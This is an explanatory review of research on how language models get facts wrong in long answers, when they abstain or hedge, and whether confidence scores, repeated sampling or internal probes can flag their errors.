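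The widest published spread of results comes from a multiple-choice test of Arctic science. In October 2026, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues put 194 questions to eight models, three times each, with no way to look up the answers (*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, 2026). Each question had four possible answers and a fifth option, "I abstain from answering". One of the four answers was correct in one version, and in the other a false answer replaced it, so abstaining was the only right choice.

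When the correct answer was available, the models declined to answer between 0.0% and 63.0% of the time. The shares of right and wrong answers in this table are calculated from the overall scores Wilcox and colleagues report and should be accurate to about a percentage point.

| Model | Declined, correct answer offered (%) | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined, correct answer removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
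| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0 | 52 | 48 | 1.5 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2 | 58 | 42 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0 | 57 | 37 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4 | 56 | 38 | 10.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1 | 45 | 19 | 46.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3 | 40 | 19 | 47.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5 | 31 | 21 | 51.0 |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0 | 34 | 3 | 74.1 |

OpenAI's models are at both ends of the range, so a model's maker is a poor guide to how willing it is to decline.

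Wilcox and colleagues call it a "false abstention" whenever a model declines to answer and the correct answer is among the options. That label is harsh, because a model that can't tell which option is correct has good reason to decline. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never declined and got 52% right, but random guessing among four options would get 25% right. If Terra guessed at random whenever it couldn't identify the correct answer, it could identify only about 36% of the answers, close to the 34% that Astra got right. Astra might have answered the questions it could and declined the rest.

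The second version of the test, which removed the correct answer from the options, is evidence against that reading. If Astra had been recalling those answers, it should have declined far more often once they were gone. Its rate of declining rose by only 11 percentage points, while the share of questions on which it chose a false answer rose from about 3% to 26%. On many questions it seems to have picked the most plausible option rather than recalled the fact. Across all eight models, removing the correct answer raised the rate of declining by about 5 points on average, and the increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

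Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic scientist reviewed even a sample, so some of the answers marked correct may be wrong. Choosing "I abstain" from a list is also easier than volunteering a doubt mid-paragraph, so Astra's 63% does not indicate how often it would hedge in a long answer.

### Why separate tests can't settle the comparison

In OpenAI's August 2025 results, gpt-5-thinking was wrong on 40% of the short questions in SimpleQA and in 3.7% of its biographical claims. These figures can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of all the questions, including those it declined, while the second is a share of the claims it chose to make. Counting only the short questions it attempted, gpt-5-thinking was wrong 42% of the time. The difference is larger for gpt-5-thinking-mini, which was wrong on 26% of all the short questions but 54% of those it attempted.

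The tests also differ in difficulty. Each SimpleQA question asks for a specific fact, but a model writing a biography can choose facts it knows and skip the others. UNCLE's requests limit that choice.

Which of two models makes fewer errors can depend on the subject. *Nature*, in an article excerpted by Human Progress, reported the AI researcher Akari Asai's test of scientific citations. Without internet access, GPT-5 got 39% of its citations wrong, about half GPT-4o's rate. On LongFact's questions about people and places, also without web access, GPT-4o got 1.1% of its claims wrong, compared with 1.4% for GPT-5.

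A model could improve in both formats without ever saying that it doesn't know something in a long answer. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model knows six of ten facts about the minor painter and guesses the other four, both when asked directly and in a biography. The developer then trains two possible replacements. When asked directly, both decline to answer on three of the four unknown facts and still guess the last one. In the biography, version A leaves those three facts out, while version B says that it doesn't know them.

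| Invented results | Old version | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers: right, wrong, declined | 6, 4, 0 | 6, 1, 3 | 6, 1, 3 |
| Biography: right, wrong, hedged, left out | 6, 4, 0, 0 | 6, 1, 0, 3 | 6, 1, 3, 0 |
| False claims in the biography | 40% | 14% | 14% |
| Unknown facts admitted in the biography | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Of the four facts Version A doesn't know, it admits not knowing three in short answers and none in the biography. That gap is much wider than the old version's, while Version B has no gap. But both versions would get the same scores in a system card that reported SimpleQA results and the share of false claims in biographies. To tell them apart, the developer would have to specify which facts the biography must cover and count the hedges separately.

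## Does a model get more facts wrong when it writes at length?

Longer passages usually contain a larger share of false claims, and the best explanation is that they go into details the model knows less well. Models also get some facts wrong in long passages even though they get them right in short answers, but it is harder to say how often.

The difference matters for getting a model to flag its own errors. Suppose a model gives the minor painter's birth year correctly whenever someone asks for it, but writes the wrong year in her biography. A program that adds hedges by checking which questions the model can answer directly would leave this error unmarked, because the model can answer that one. If the biography names the wrong teacher because the model can't name the right one even when asked directly, the same check has a good chance of catching the error.

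UNCLE found that all ten models stated fewer of their known facts correctly in long answers. This was a first sign that some errors are the kind the check would miss, but UNCLE's scoring counted omissions as errors.

### The same five facts, asked separately and together

In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) built a benchmark, SLAQ, to measure the mismatch between models' short and long answers. They took 600 topics from Wikipedia, half popular and half obscure, in 15 categories such as algebra, astronomy and theology. OpenAI's o3-mini-high read each article and wrote five short questions, plus one long query that includes all five. The researchers checked the questions by hand and corrected the 2% that had errors. One long query asks for a discussion of the Punic Wars that covers when the first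 war occurred, how long the wars lasted, which two powers fought, who the famous Carthaginian general was and what he crossed Italy with.

Sixteen open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, answered the 3,000 short questions and the 600 long queries. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then marked each fact correct or incorrect, counting facts missing from the long answer as incorrect. The grading had no category for "I don't know", so that response got the same mark as a wrong answer. SLAQ therefore shows whether a model's knowledge carries over from one format to the other, but not whether the model admits uncertainty as reliably in both.

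Most models got between 30% and 50% of the facts right in both short and long answers. Short answers were more accurate for every model except Gemma-3 1B and Llama-3 1B, the two smallest, which got few facts right either way. For nearly every model, the short and long answers were either both right or both wrong on 73% to 78% of facts.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues stress that more of these matches came from two wrong answers than from two right ones. Their evidence is a "signed alignment" score, which gives a fact +1 if both answers are right, −1 if both are wrong and 0 if they differ. All 16 models scored below zero, from −0.01 to −0.51. But this score contains no information about consistency. If *S* and *L* are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each fact's score is simply *S* + *L* − 1, so over all the facts

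$$\text{signed alignment} = \text{short accuracy} + \text{long accuracy} - 1.$$

A negative score only means that the model's accuracy, averaged over the two formats, was below 50%.

The identity also casts doubt on another of their conclusions, that consistency doesn't improve with scale because the match rate is about 75% for large and small models alike. A model with a signed score of −0.51 has an average accuracy of about 25%. If its successes in the two formats were unrelated, its answers would still match on about 63% of facts, because most would be wrong both times. For a model scoring −0.01, the chance rate is only about 50%, so a 75% match rate is a better result for the more accurate model.

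The remaining quarter of facts, which a model got right in only one format, are the ones that matter for hedging. Most were right in the short answer and wrong in the long one, but a good number must have been the reverse. For example, if a model got 45% of facts right in short answers and 40% in long ones, and 25% didn't match, then 15% were right only in the short answers and 10% only in the long ones.

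Some of these mismatches are grading errors. Gemini agreed with a human annotator on 92.0% of the short answers and 94.8% of the long ones. If its errors in the two formats were independent, a perfectly consistent model would still look inconsistent on about 12% of facts. Some of the other mismatches probably involve facts that the model only partly knows, where any change of wording could change the answer. Asking each short question again in different words would have shown how often rewording alone does this.

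### Why the fifth fact does worse than the first

In the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues attribute this to a cumulative load from handling several requests at once.

However, their description gives no sign that they shuffled the questions. The instructions told o3-mini-high to write questions one to five and then a long query listing them, and in the Punic Wars example the questions appear in the same order in both. A model writing questions from an encyclopedia article may well start with the basic facts and move on to minor details, which would make the fifth question harder than the first in any format.

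Comparing accuracy across the five short questions would be an easy way to find out, because the researchers had already graded all the short answers, but they don't report these figures. If accuracy is also about 20 points lower on the fifth short question than on the first, position in the long answer explains little, but if it is level across the five, the drop comes from the long format.

Research on saving money by putting several unrelated questions in one prompt gives some reason to expect a real effect. *Batch Prompting* (2023) found that accuracy fell as the number of questions per prompt grew. *Auto-Demo Prompting* (2024) describes later work in which the order of the items changed the results, which is another reason to shuffle them.

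In SLAQ's long responses, right and wrong answers also came in runs. The models got the next fact right about 30% of the time after a wrong answer, but 57% of the time after four right answers in a row. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues call this momentum and take it as confirmation that errors lead to more errors.

Runs like these would also appear if no answer had any effect on the next. Suppose half the topics are easy and half are hard, and a model gets each fact right 60% of the time on easy topics and 20% of the time on hard ones. Four right answers in a row then almost guarantee that the topic is easy, so the fifth answer is probably right as well. This invented example comes close to SLAQ's figures:

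| Answers just before | Next fact right in SLAQ (%) | Next fact right in the invented example (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Three wrong | 24 | 24 |
| One right | 45 | 50 |
| Four right | 57 | 60 |

SLAQ deliberately mixes popular and obscure topics, so its questions vary widely in difficulty. The runs are therefore very weak evidence that one error causes another.

### What happens inside the model

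Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also looked for a difference in the models' internal workings. They chose 240 facts, 60 from each of four small Qwen models. Both answers were right for half of the facts, and only one was right for the rest. They switched off one component of the model at a time and measured how much this weakened its preference for each word of the answer. They then collected components, starting with the most important, until these restored 90% of the original preference.

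The short and long answers shared more components when both were right. The overlap (shared components divided by all components in either set) averaged 0.316 for these facts and 0.272 for the others. A simple classifier using six such measures distinguished the two groups with 76% or 78% accuracy (the study gives both figures), compared with 50% for guessing.

This might mean that a model sometimes retrieves a fact differently when it writes a passage. But when only one of the two answers is right, they usually contain different words, which may need different components whatever the format. Comparing these pairs with pairs of short answers, one right and one wrong, would show how much of the gap is due to length.

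### Running out of well-known facts

SLAQ fixes the facts in advance, but in ordinary use, a model that has to write more also has to choose more things to say. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects accuracy. GPT-4o wrote biographies of the 183 people in the FActScore set, at lengths from 100 to 500 words. A program split the biographies into atomic claims and checked them against Wikipedia, then searched Google for any claim that Wikipedia didn't support. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 89% of claims.

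The share of true claims was 94.5% in biographies of about 100 words, 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at 500. In descriptions of things other than people, such as viruses and historical events, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. These drops are small, but longer text also contains more claims. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography contains between eight and nine times as many false claims as a 100-word one.

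Under the same assumption, about 10% of the claims in the second hundred words would be false, as would about 11% of those in the next three hundred. The first hundred words therefore seem unusually accurate, and accuracy may not keep falling after that. These rates are approximate because GPT-4o wrote a new biography for each length instead of extending the old one.

Zhao and colleagues considered three possible causes of lower factual accuracy in longer answers: early errors lead to later ones, a long preceding text makes accuracy harder to maintain, or the model runs out of facts it can recall reliably and uses less certain ones. They call the last "facts exhaustion".

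To test the effect of preceding text, they asked GPT-4o for biographies in two sections. The first covered the person's early life or personal life and varied from 100 to 500 words. The second covered the person's career, always in about 200 words, and they scored only that section. Its accuracy barely changed as the first section got longer. When the first section covered early life, accuracy fell from 92.50% to 92.26% as that section grew to about 400 words. When it covered personal life, accuracy rose from 92.49% to 92.79%.

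To test for exhaustion, the researchers kept the total length at 400 words and varied the number of topics. GPT-4o wrote either 400 words on one part of a person's life or 200 words on each of two parts. They combined the answers so that both conditions covered the same topics in equal amounts. Spreading the words over two topics raised accuracy by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points. For example, accuracy on early life and personal life rose from 82.49% to 85.35%.

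This is good evidence that depth matters more than length, at least for GPT-4o. There is usually too little to know about someone's childhood to fill 400 words, so the model has to add something. In one example, a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru correctly gives 2010 as the year he began leading the Andhra Pradesh High Court, but the 200-word version gives 2009.

That example doesn't fit the explanation neatly, because GPT-4o gave the right year in the shorter text and so can't simply have run out of knowledge about the appointment. Zhao and colleagues did not ask the model short questions about the false claims, and they acknowledge that they couldn't observe its knowledge directly. Most of the added errors may concern facts that GPT-4o would also get wrong in a short answer, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

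An older study of biographies is consistent with the same explanation. In *Know When To Stop*, Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) looked for the point in each text that best separated earlier true claims from later false ones. The score was the average of the share of true claims before that point and the share of false claims after it. Llama 2 70B averaged 0.78 over 500 people, and GPT-4 did about the same. Choosing the best point for each text inflates the score, so the researchers compared the biographies with randomly reordered versions. They found a statistically significant separation in more than 40% of Llama 2's texts.

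In 37% of the biographies, the turning point fell within the first tenth of the claims. Cutting each biography off at its turning point would have raised the share of true claims from 45% to 82%, but it would have reduced the average length from 44 claims to 10 and removed more than half of the true ones. A real system couldn't do this, since finding the turning point requires knowing which claims are false. Spataru and colleagues describe the pattern as drift, but a model that starts with the facts it is most likely to get right would also produce it.

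### Whether early errors cause later ones

The idea that errors build on each other goes back to Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then justified it. Asked about 9,677, which is prime, GPT-4 said no and explained that it equals 13 × 745. (That product is 9,685.)

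The researchers then took the false claims out of these explanations and asked about each one in a new conversation. ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false claims as wrong, and GPT-4 identified 87%. GPT-4, for instance, rejected its claim that 13 divides 9,677. Every claim in this check was false, so a general tendency to answer "no" would also have raised the figures. Still, it is the clearest example of a long answer containing errors that the model could reject when asked about them separately.

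Telling the models to think step by step before answering removed most of the wrong answers. The models got all the senator questions right and had error rates of at most 10% on the primes and 30% on the flights. Zhang and colleagues expected snowballing to occur in open-ended writing as well, but they didn't test it. Open-ended writing differs from these tests because a wrong birth year in a biography doesn't force the model to invent a teacher, whereas any factors a model gives after saying that a prime number isn't prime must be false.

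Zhao and colleagues tested whether early errors lead to later ones, known as snowballing, in biographies. They had a model insert errors into the first sentence, such as the wrong birth date for Harrison Ford, and had GPT-4o continue from there. The inserted errors lowered the share of true claims in the first sentence from 97.1% to 83.0%. The share fell only from 92.0% to 91.5% in the second sentence, and it rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%, over everything after the first sentence. In one biography, the altered first sentence moved the radio host Mike Trivisonno from Cleveland to Cincinnati, but GPT-4o then described his long-running show in Cleveland.

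They also checked whether false claims cluster in unaltered biographies. Their measure subtracts each biography's own error rate, which removes most of the difference between well-known and obscure people that could explain the runs in SLAQ. The correlation between adjacent claims was about 0.1 for GPT-4o and 0.18 for Llama-3.1-8B, and claims further apart were not significantly correlated. Even the small correlation between adjacent claims may arise because splitting one false sentence can produce two false claims.

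*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for snowballing. It covers 11 open models from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama-3 families, and in nearly all of them false claims became more common toward the end of an answer. For Qwen3-32B, on one set of general prompts, the rate rose from about 11% at the start to about 28% at the end. The analysis gives each answer its own baseline, so a few very difficult subjects can't explain the trend. But it doesn't hold the facts constant, and a model that states its best-known facts first would show the same rise.

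Chakrabarti also reports that one false claim makes another more likely, and that the effect grows with model size. In answers that contained both true and false claims, the next claim from Qwen3-8B was false 50% of the time after a false claim and 29% of the time after a true one, a ratio of 1.71. For Qwen3-0.6B, the ratio was only 1.08. Leaving out the answers that were entirely true or entirely false controls for only a little of the difference in difficulty, because an answer with one false claim out of twenty and an answer with nineteen both remain in the sample.

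The study does include an intervention, in which a larger model from the same family calculated probabilities for each next word while a smaller model wrote. Wherever the two models' probabilities differed greatly, the procedure adjusted the smaller model's probabilities to spread the difference more evenly across the possible words, while keeping its average size the same. This cut false claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. But the adjustment depends on the larger model's probabilities, and so partly on its knowledge, which means it could prevent a later error directly, whether or not an earlier error would have caused it.

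A cleaner method is to edit only what the model has already written. Amit and colleagues did this in one of their tasks with a single correct answer, where the model replaces each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G). An earlier mistake in this task doesn't change which letter should come next. Even so, inserting errors into the earlier part of an answer made the next letter less likely to be right, and correcting errors made it more likely, though by less. The length of the answer also had a separate effect, almost all of it within about the first 67 letters.

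So early errors can cause later ones even when there is no logical connection. But copying letters differs greatly from recalling facts, because a model with many wrong pairs in its own output may infer that the rule has changed, whereas a false birth year doesn't suggest a new rule for the rest of a biography. The test with altered first sentences is more relevant to biographies, and it found almost no effect, though it covered only mild errors at the start of the text. Giving the painter the wrong profession might cause more later errors than giving her the wrong birthday.

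### An experiment that could separate the explanations

These explanations are mostly compatible. A model can run out of familiar facts in a free biography, lose track of some items when the user lists five, and stick to an early mistake when the rest of the answer depends on it. Exhaustion is the best-supported reason why longer biographies contain more errors. It can't explain why a model gets the same listed fact right in a short answer and wrong in a long one, because the user chose the facts in that case.

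To separate them, researchers could start with SLAQ's topics and make three changes. They could rotate the five questions so that each fact appears once in every position. They could edit the model's earlier answers, making them all true or all false, before it reaches the next fact. And they could let the model write freely about the same topics, then turn each false claim into a short question and ask it several times. The explanations predict different results:

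| Explanation | Rotating the questions | Editing the earlier answers | Asking about the false claims directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The later facts are less familiar | Each fact does equally well in any position | No effect | The model usually fails again |
| Several requests at once interfere | Any fact does worse in a later position | No effect | The model often answers correctly |
| Early errors cause later ones | A fact does worse after difficult facts | True answers help and false ones hurt | The model often answers correctly |

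Rotation would take 3,000 long answers per model, five for each topic. The researchers would also need to repeat the short questions in new wording, to measure how much the answers vary when the format stays the same. They should record wrong, missing and hedged facts separately. The 69.9% of fifth facts that SLAQ marked incorrect could include facts the model left out or said it didn't know, which don't mislead the reader the way a wrong answer does.

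## Does the model register doubts that its long answer does not state?

Language models often show measurable signs that a claim in a long answer is doubtful, but they rarely express that doubt. These signs miss many false claims, and they may be better for identifying subjects the model knows little about than for finding the wrong sentence in a biography.

A model writing a biography of a minor painter might give her birth year as 1868 without hedging. It may have learned the year from a misprint in an auction catalogue and register no doubt about it. Or it may have rated 1868 only slightly likelier than several other years and still stated it confidently. Training or prompting could teach a model to say when it is choosing between several years, but catching the misprint requires checking an outside source.

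"Doubt" here means only a measurable pattern that predicts errors. Researchers look for it in a model's answers to follow-up questions, in its repeated attempts at the same text, and in its internal activity.

### Measuring confidence in a single claim

One approach is to take a claim from the biography, such as "She was born in 1868", and ask the model whether it is true. Researchers use the probability that the model gives to the word "True" as its confidence.

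The other approach is to have the model write the biography again several times and count how many new versions support the claim:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\text{new versions that support the claim}}{\text{all new versions}}$$

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) compared the two approaches on seven open models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families. The models wrote biographies, answered questions from LongFact and described things that people had asked chatbots about. GPT-4o split the answers into atomic claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google results.

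The study measures calibration error by sorting claims into bands by confidence. In each band *b*, it compares the average confidence with the share of claims that are true, then averages the differences, giving more weight to bands with more claims:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share true}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\bigr|$$

It also reports AUROC, here the chance that a true claim gets a higher confidence score than a false one (0.5 is guessing). These are the results for Llama-3-8B's biographies:

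| How the researchers measured confidence | Calibration error (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Asked whether the claim is true | 32.6 | 0.745 |
| Asked the same, with the original context | 35.5 | 0.745 |
| Asked for a score from 0 to 10 | 26.8 | 0.711 |
| Counted new versions that support the claim | 10.0 | 0.831 |
| Counted the same, ignoring versions that don't mention the claim | 37.4 | 0.642 |

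Counting new versions worked best, but its error was still around 10 percentage points for most models. The researchers put the error of a well-calibrated model at close to 1%.

AUROC matters more than calibration error for hedging. If a model gave 95% confidence to every true claim and 85% to every false one, it would be badly overconfident, yet a rule that hedged everything below 90% would hedge all the false claims and none of the true ones. A model's scores can also have a low calibration error but separate true claims from false ones poorly. On LongFact, Llama-3-8B's scores from 0 to 10 had a calibration error of only 3.5%, but their AUROC was 0.669. If most of the claims in a set are true, a model can get a low error by giving nearly all of them a high score.

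Ignoring the versions that don't mention a claim cut the best AUROC from 0.831 to 0.642 (bottom row of the table). Much of the signal must therefore come from claims that the model includes in one version and leaves out of others, and relatively little from versions that contradict each other. A model might leave out the painter's teacher because it is unsure of the name or because the teacher is a minor detail. Zhao and colleagues' work on longer biographies suggests that minor details are also more often wrong, so part of the 0.831 may reflect how obscure a claim is.

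Asking and counting seem to detect partly different errors, since combining them raised the AUROC to 0.852 and cut the calibration error to 4.1%. Larger models were also better calibrated when asked. On biographies, the calibration error of the 0-to-10 scores fell from 26.8% for Llama-3-8B to 10.6% for Llama-3-70B, although the AUROC barely rose, from 0.711 to 0.732. Model size made little difference to the counting method.

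### Doubting a subject and doubting a sentence

The same study found that confidence was less well calibrated for single claims than for whole responses. That was true in 41 of the 45 comparisons it reports for its three smallest models. For Llama-3-8B's biographies, the best method's error was 10.0% for claims and 5.6% for responses.

Part of this comes from averaging, which can cancel out errors in the scores of individual claims. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to half the claims in each biography and 50% to the other half, but 70% of the claims in each half are true. Every claim's score is off by 20 points, yet the average confidence for each biography, 70%, is exactly right. A response-level score can therefore look excellent and still be useless for deciding which sentence to hedge.

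A similar problem affects AUROC when researchers pool claims from many biographies. In this invented example, a model gives every claim about a person the same confidence:

| Subject | Claims | True | Confidence in every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A famous painter | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| The minor painter | 10 | 3 | 40% |

The pooled AUROC is 0.81, nearly as high as the best result for Llama-3-8B. But within either biography it is 0.5, because the scores there don't separate true claims from false ones. A model could use this signal to warn the reader that it knows little about the minor painter, but not to choose which claims to hedge.

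Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. On tasks with exact solutions, including the DNA and matrix tasks, they measured how well confidence separated right items from wrong ones within a single answer. For many models, the AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.7, so confidence was often little better than chance. When they pooled different answers, confidence was more informative about whole lines, such as a row of a matrix, than about single items.

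These tasks don't test recall of facts, so the figures may not apply to biographies. They are still good evidence that a long answer's confidence scores can look useful in aggregate but fail to show which parts of the answer need hedging.

Reasoning before answering made models' confidence less useful for identifying their errors. Amit and colleagues compared ordinary models with otherwise identical ones trained to reason, and also tried prompting the ordinary ones to think step by step. Reasoning raised the share of correct items by 78% in relative terms but lowered AUROC by 23%. If the same happens with facts, newer reasoning models will make fewer errors, but their confidence will be less useful for finding the errors that remain.

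### Whether length weakens the signal

In *LITCAB*, Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023) made an early attempt to compare answers of different lengths. They assembled eight tasks with answers ranging from phrases to paragraphs, and measured a model's confidence by the probabilities it gave to its own words. For paragraphs, they had GPT-3.5 extract each claim and find the words that expressed it. They then averaged the probabilities of those words and had GPT-4 check the claim against Wikipedia.

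Llama2-7B's calibration error averaged about 13% on the three phrase tasks, 11% on the two sentence tasks and 17% on the three paragraph tasks. The error varied widely among the paragraph tasks. It was 4.5% for encyclopedia-style descriptions, the lowest of all eight tasks, 16.9% for biographies and 29.0% for questions with many answers. The subject and the type of request evidently matter at least as much as the length.

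The LitCab paper also reports that larger models in the same family were better calibrated on phrases but not necessarily on sentences and paragraphs. Vicuna-13B, made by training LLaMA-13B on conversations, was worse calibrated than the original. LitCab itself, a small added layer that adjusts word probabilities, cut Llama2-7B's average calibration error from 13.7% to 9.3% but hardly changed the error on biographies (16.9% to 16.6%).

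Confidence also changes within an answer. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* divided each response's claims into five equal groups, from beginning to end. The models' average confidence, measured by asking them about the claims, fell steadily from the first group to the last. Accuracy often falls later in an answer too, so the models' judgments of their own claims may register some of that decline.

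With the counting method, confidence was lowest in the middle of the answer. The researchers suggest that openings and endings make general statements that recur in every version, such as that a person is famous, while the middle gives details that vary. If so, the dip reflects which details the model mentions and is weak evidence of how sure the model is.

### Turning each claim back into a short question

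Comparing new versions of a long answer can also miss doubt altogether. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes a model that got a historical figure's profession wrong and invented a life story to match. New versions of the biography were very similar, which would normally indicate confidence. But when the researchers asked only about the profession, in a separate session, the model's answers were inconsistent, a sign of doubt that the biographies had not shown.

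Like Farquhar and colleagues, they turn every claim into short questions, which the model answers without seeing the biography. The model then estimates how much its answers contradict the claim and the claims before it. On a scale where 1 means no contradiction, GPT-4o scored 0.93 for biographies and Mistral Small 0.68. On LongFact, where most subjects are better known, GPT-4o scored 0.97 and Mistral Small 0.91.

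These scores don't translate directly into a share of doubtful claims. The model itself judges what counts as a contradiction, and one wrong profession early in the text can count against many later claims. A contradiction also doesn't show that the model was unsure, since it might confidently give one answer in the biography and another to the question.

Adding the short questions to a count of supporting versions helped only modestly in finding false claims. Across six models, the average AUROC rose from 0.833 to 0.864 for biographies and from 0.723 to 0.740 for LongFact. It is unclear exactly how Fan and colleagues combined the two signals. Their published formula multiplies agreement between versions by contradiction in the answers, which gives a score of zero both to a claim that every version supports and no answer contradicts, and to a claim that no version supports. The code may handle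 these cases more sensibly.

They also excluded responses that refused to answer, which makes their methods easier to compare but removes some of the cases in which a model expressed doubt.

### Signals inside the model

A model's internal activity may contain information that its words don't. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. They had models write long, detailed answers and used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label each item as supported or not. They then trained a "linear probe", a simple formula that uses the model's internal activity at each word to estimate the probability that the word belongs to an invented item.

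The detectors were tested on long answers to LongFact prompts and short answers to trivia questions. The figures are AUROCs, which measure how well a detector separates invented or wrong items from correct ones.

| Signal | Llama-3.1-8B, short | Llama-3.1-8B, long | Llama-3.3-70B, short | Llama-3.3-70B, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of next-word probabilities | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
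| Linear probe | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Probe plus small changes to the model | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Every signal was weaker in long answers, but the probes weakened much less than the next-word probabilities. This suggests that long text obscures doubt more in the model's choice of words than in its internal activity. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets cover different facts and labeling is harder in long text. When Obeso and colleagues planted known errors in long passages, their labeling method caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

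They also tested whether a probe trained on one format works on the other. On short answers, probes trained only on long ones came within 0.05 AUROC of those trained on short ones. On long answers, probes trained only on short ones scored about 0.10 below those trained on long ones, however many training examples they had. So the two formats share much of the signal, but a probe trained on answers to trivia questions misses some of the signal in long answers.

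Even the best detectors caught only about 70% of the invented items in long answers when set to wrongly flag 10% of the real ones. In an answer with 100 items, 20 of them invented, such a detector would flag 14 invented items and 8 real ones. If a more accurate model invented only 5, the detector would flag 3 or 4 of them and 9 or 10 real ones, so a larger share of its warnings would be false.

A probe's success doesn't prove that the model registered doubt about its own claim. Probes trained on one model also worked on text by other models, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC. They may therefore respond to the kinds of detail that are often invented, such as obscure legal citations, as well as to gaps in the writing model's knowledge.

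Stronger evidence that models use such signals comes from short questions. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for patterns of activity, called features, that appear when a model reads a familiar or unfamiliar name. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature responded to unfamiliar athletes, films, cities and songs, including an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

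Ferrando and colleagues did not test long answers, but they found that artificially strengthening the feature for unfamiliar names made the chat version of the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar subjects. It could also make the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the feature for familiar names led the model to make up an answer about an invented player. The effects were similar but weaker in two larger models. In an earlier Gemma model, another "unknown" feature distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732, although the model had answered every question.

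In a 2025 article in Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, again using short questions. Features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar, and the model replied that it had no definitive record of him. When they asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. His familiar name had partly suppressed the refusal, even though the model lacked the answer. When the researchers weakened the familiar-name features enough, the model declined to answer.

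This could help explain why hedges are so rare in long answers. A biography is usually about someone whose name the model recognizes, and it may repeat that name in every paragraph. If recognition suppresses doubt about the person's papers, it might also suppress doubt about their birthday or teachers. Nobody has shown this in long text, and the researchers caution that their account of short answers is incomplete. They had to change the features by large amounts to get clear effects.

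The "I don't know" features also respond to things other than whether the model knows the answer. According to a later article in Transformer Circuits Thread, asking a model to play a child made one such feature more active, even though the model could normally answer the question.

### Why a model might answer despite a warning sign

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, questions that had no definite answer or came with too little information. Before each model wrote anything, they compared its score for the most likely first word of an answer with its score for the most likely first word of a reply such as "I don't know". In 97.6% of cases, the model went on to give the kind of reply whose first word had scored higher.

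The difference between the scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811. Even so, the models leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the total. Those that favored answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that favored declining, which were often too weak to reverse the decision. The researchers conclude that the failure is one "of control rather than of knowledge".

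Strengthening the components that favor declining mainly made the models more cautious, so it gives that conclusion only limited support. Wrongful answers fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but wrongful refusals rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small classifier that read the same components provides better evidence. It made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own scores did, and it reduced wrongful refusals from 32.0% to 12.7%. The models evidently carried useful information that their first word did not reflect.

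However, the study doesn't cover the minor painter's birth year. That question has an answer, which the model lacks, and Nguyen and colleagues exclude wrong answers to answerable questions. Their measure also applies before the model writes its first word, whereas a biography can safely begin with the painter's name and only much later reach a date that warrants doubt.

### How much doubt could go unvoiced

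In UNCLE's long answers, Llama-3-8B hedged about 1% of the facts it knew and 1% of those it didn't. A confidence signal with an AUROC of 0.831, the best single result for its biographies, would have let it hedge about 17% of the unknown facts while still hedging only 1% of the known ones. Asking about each claim gives an AUROC of 0.745, which would have let it hedge about 8%. These are rough estimates that assume the scores for true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width.

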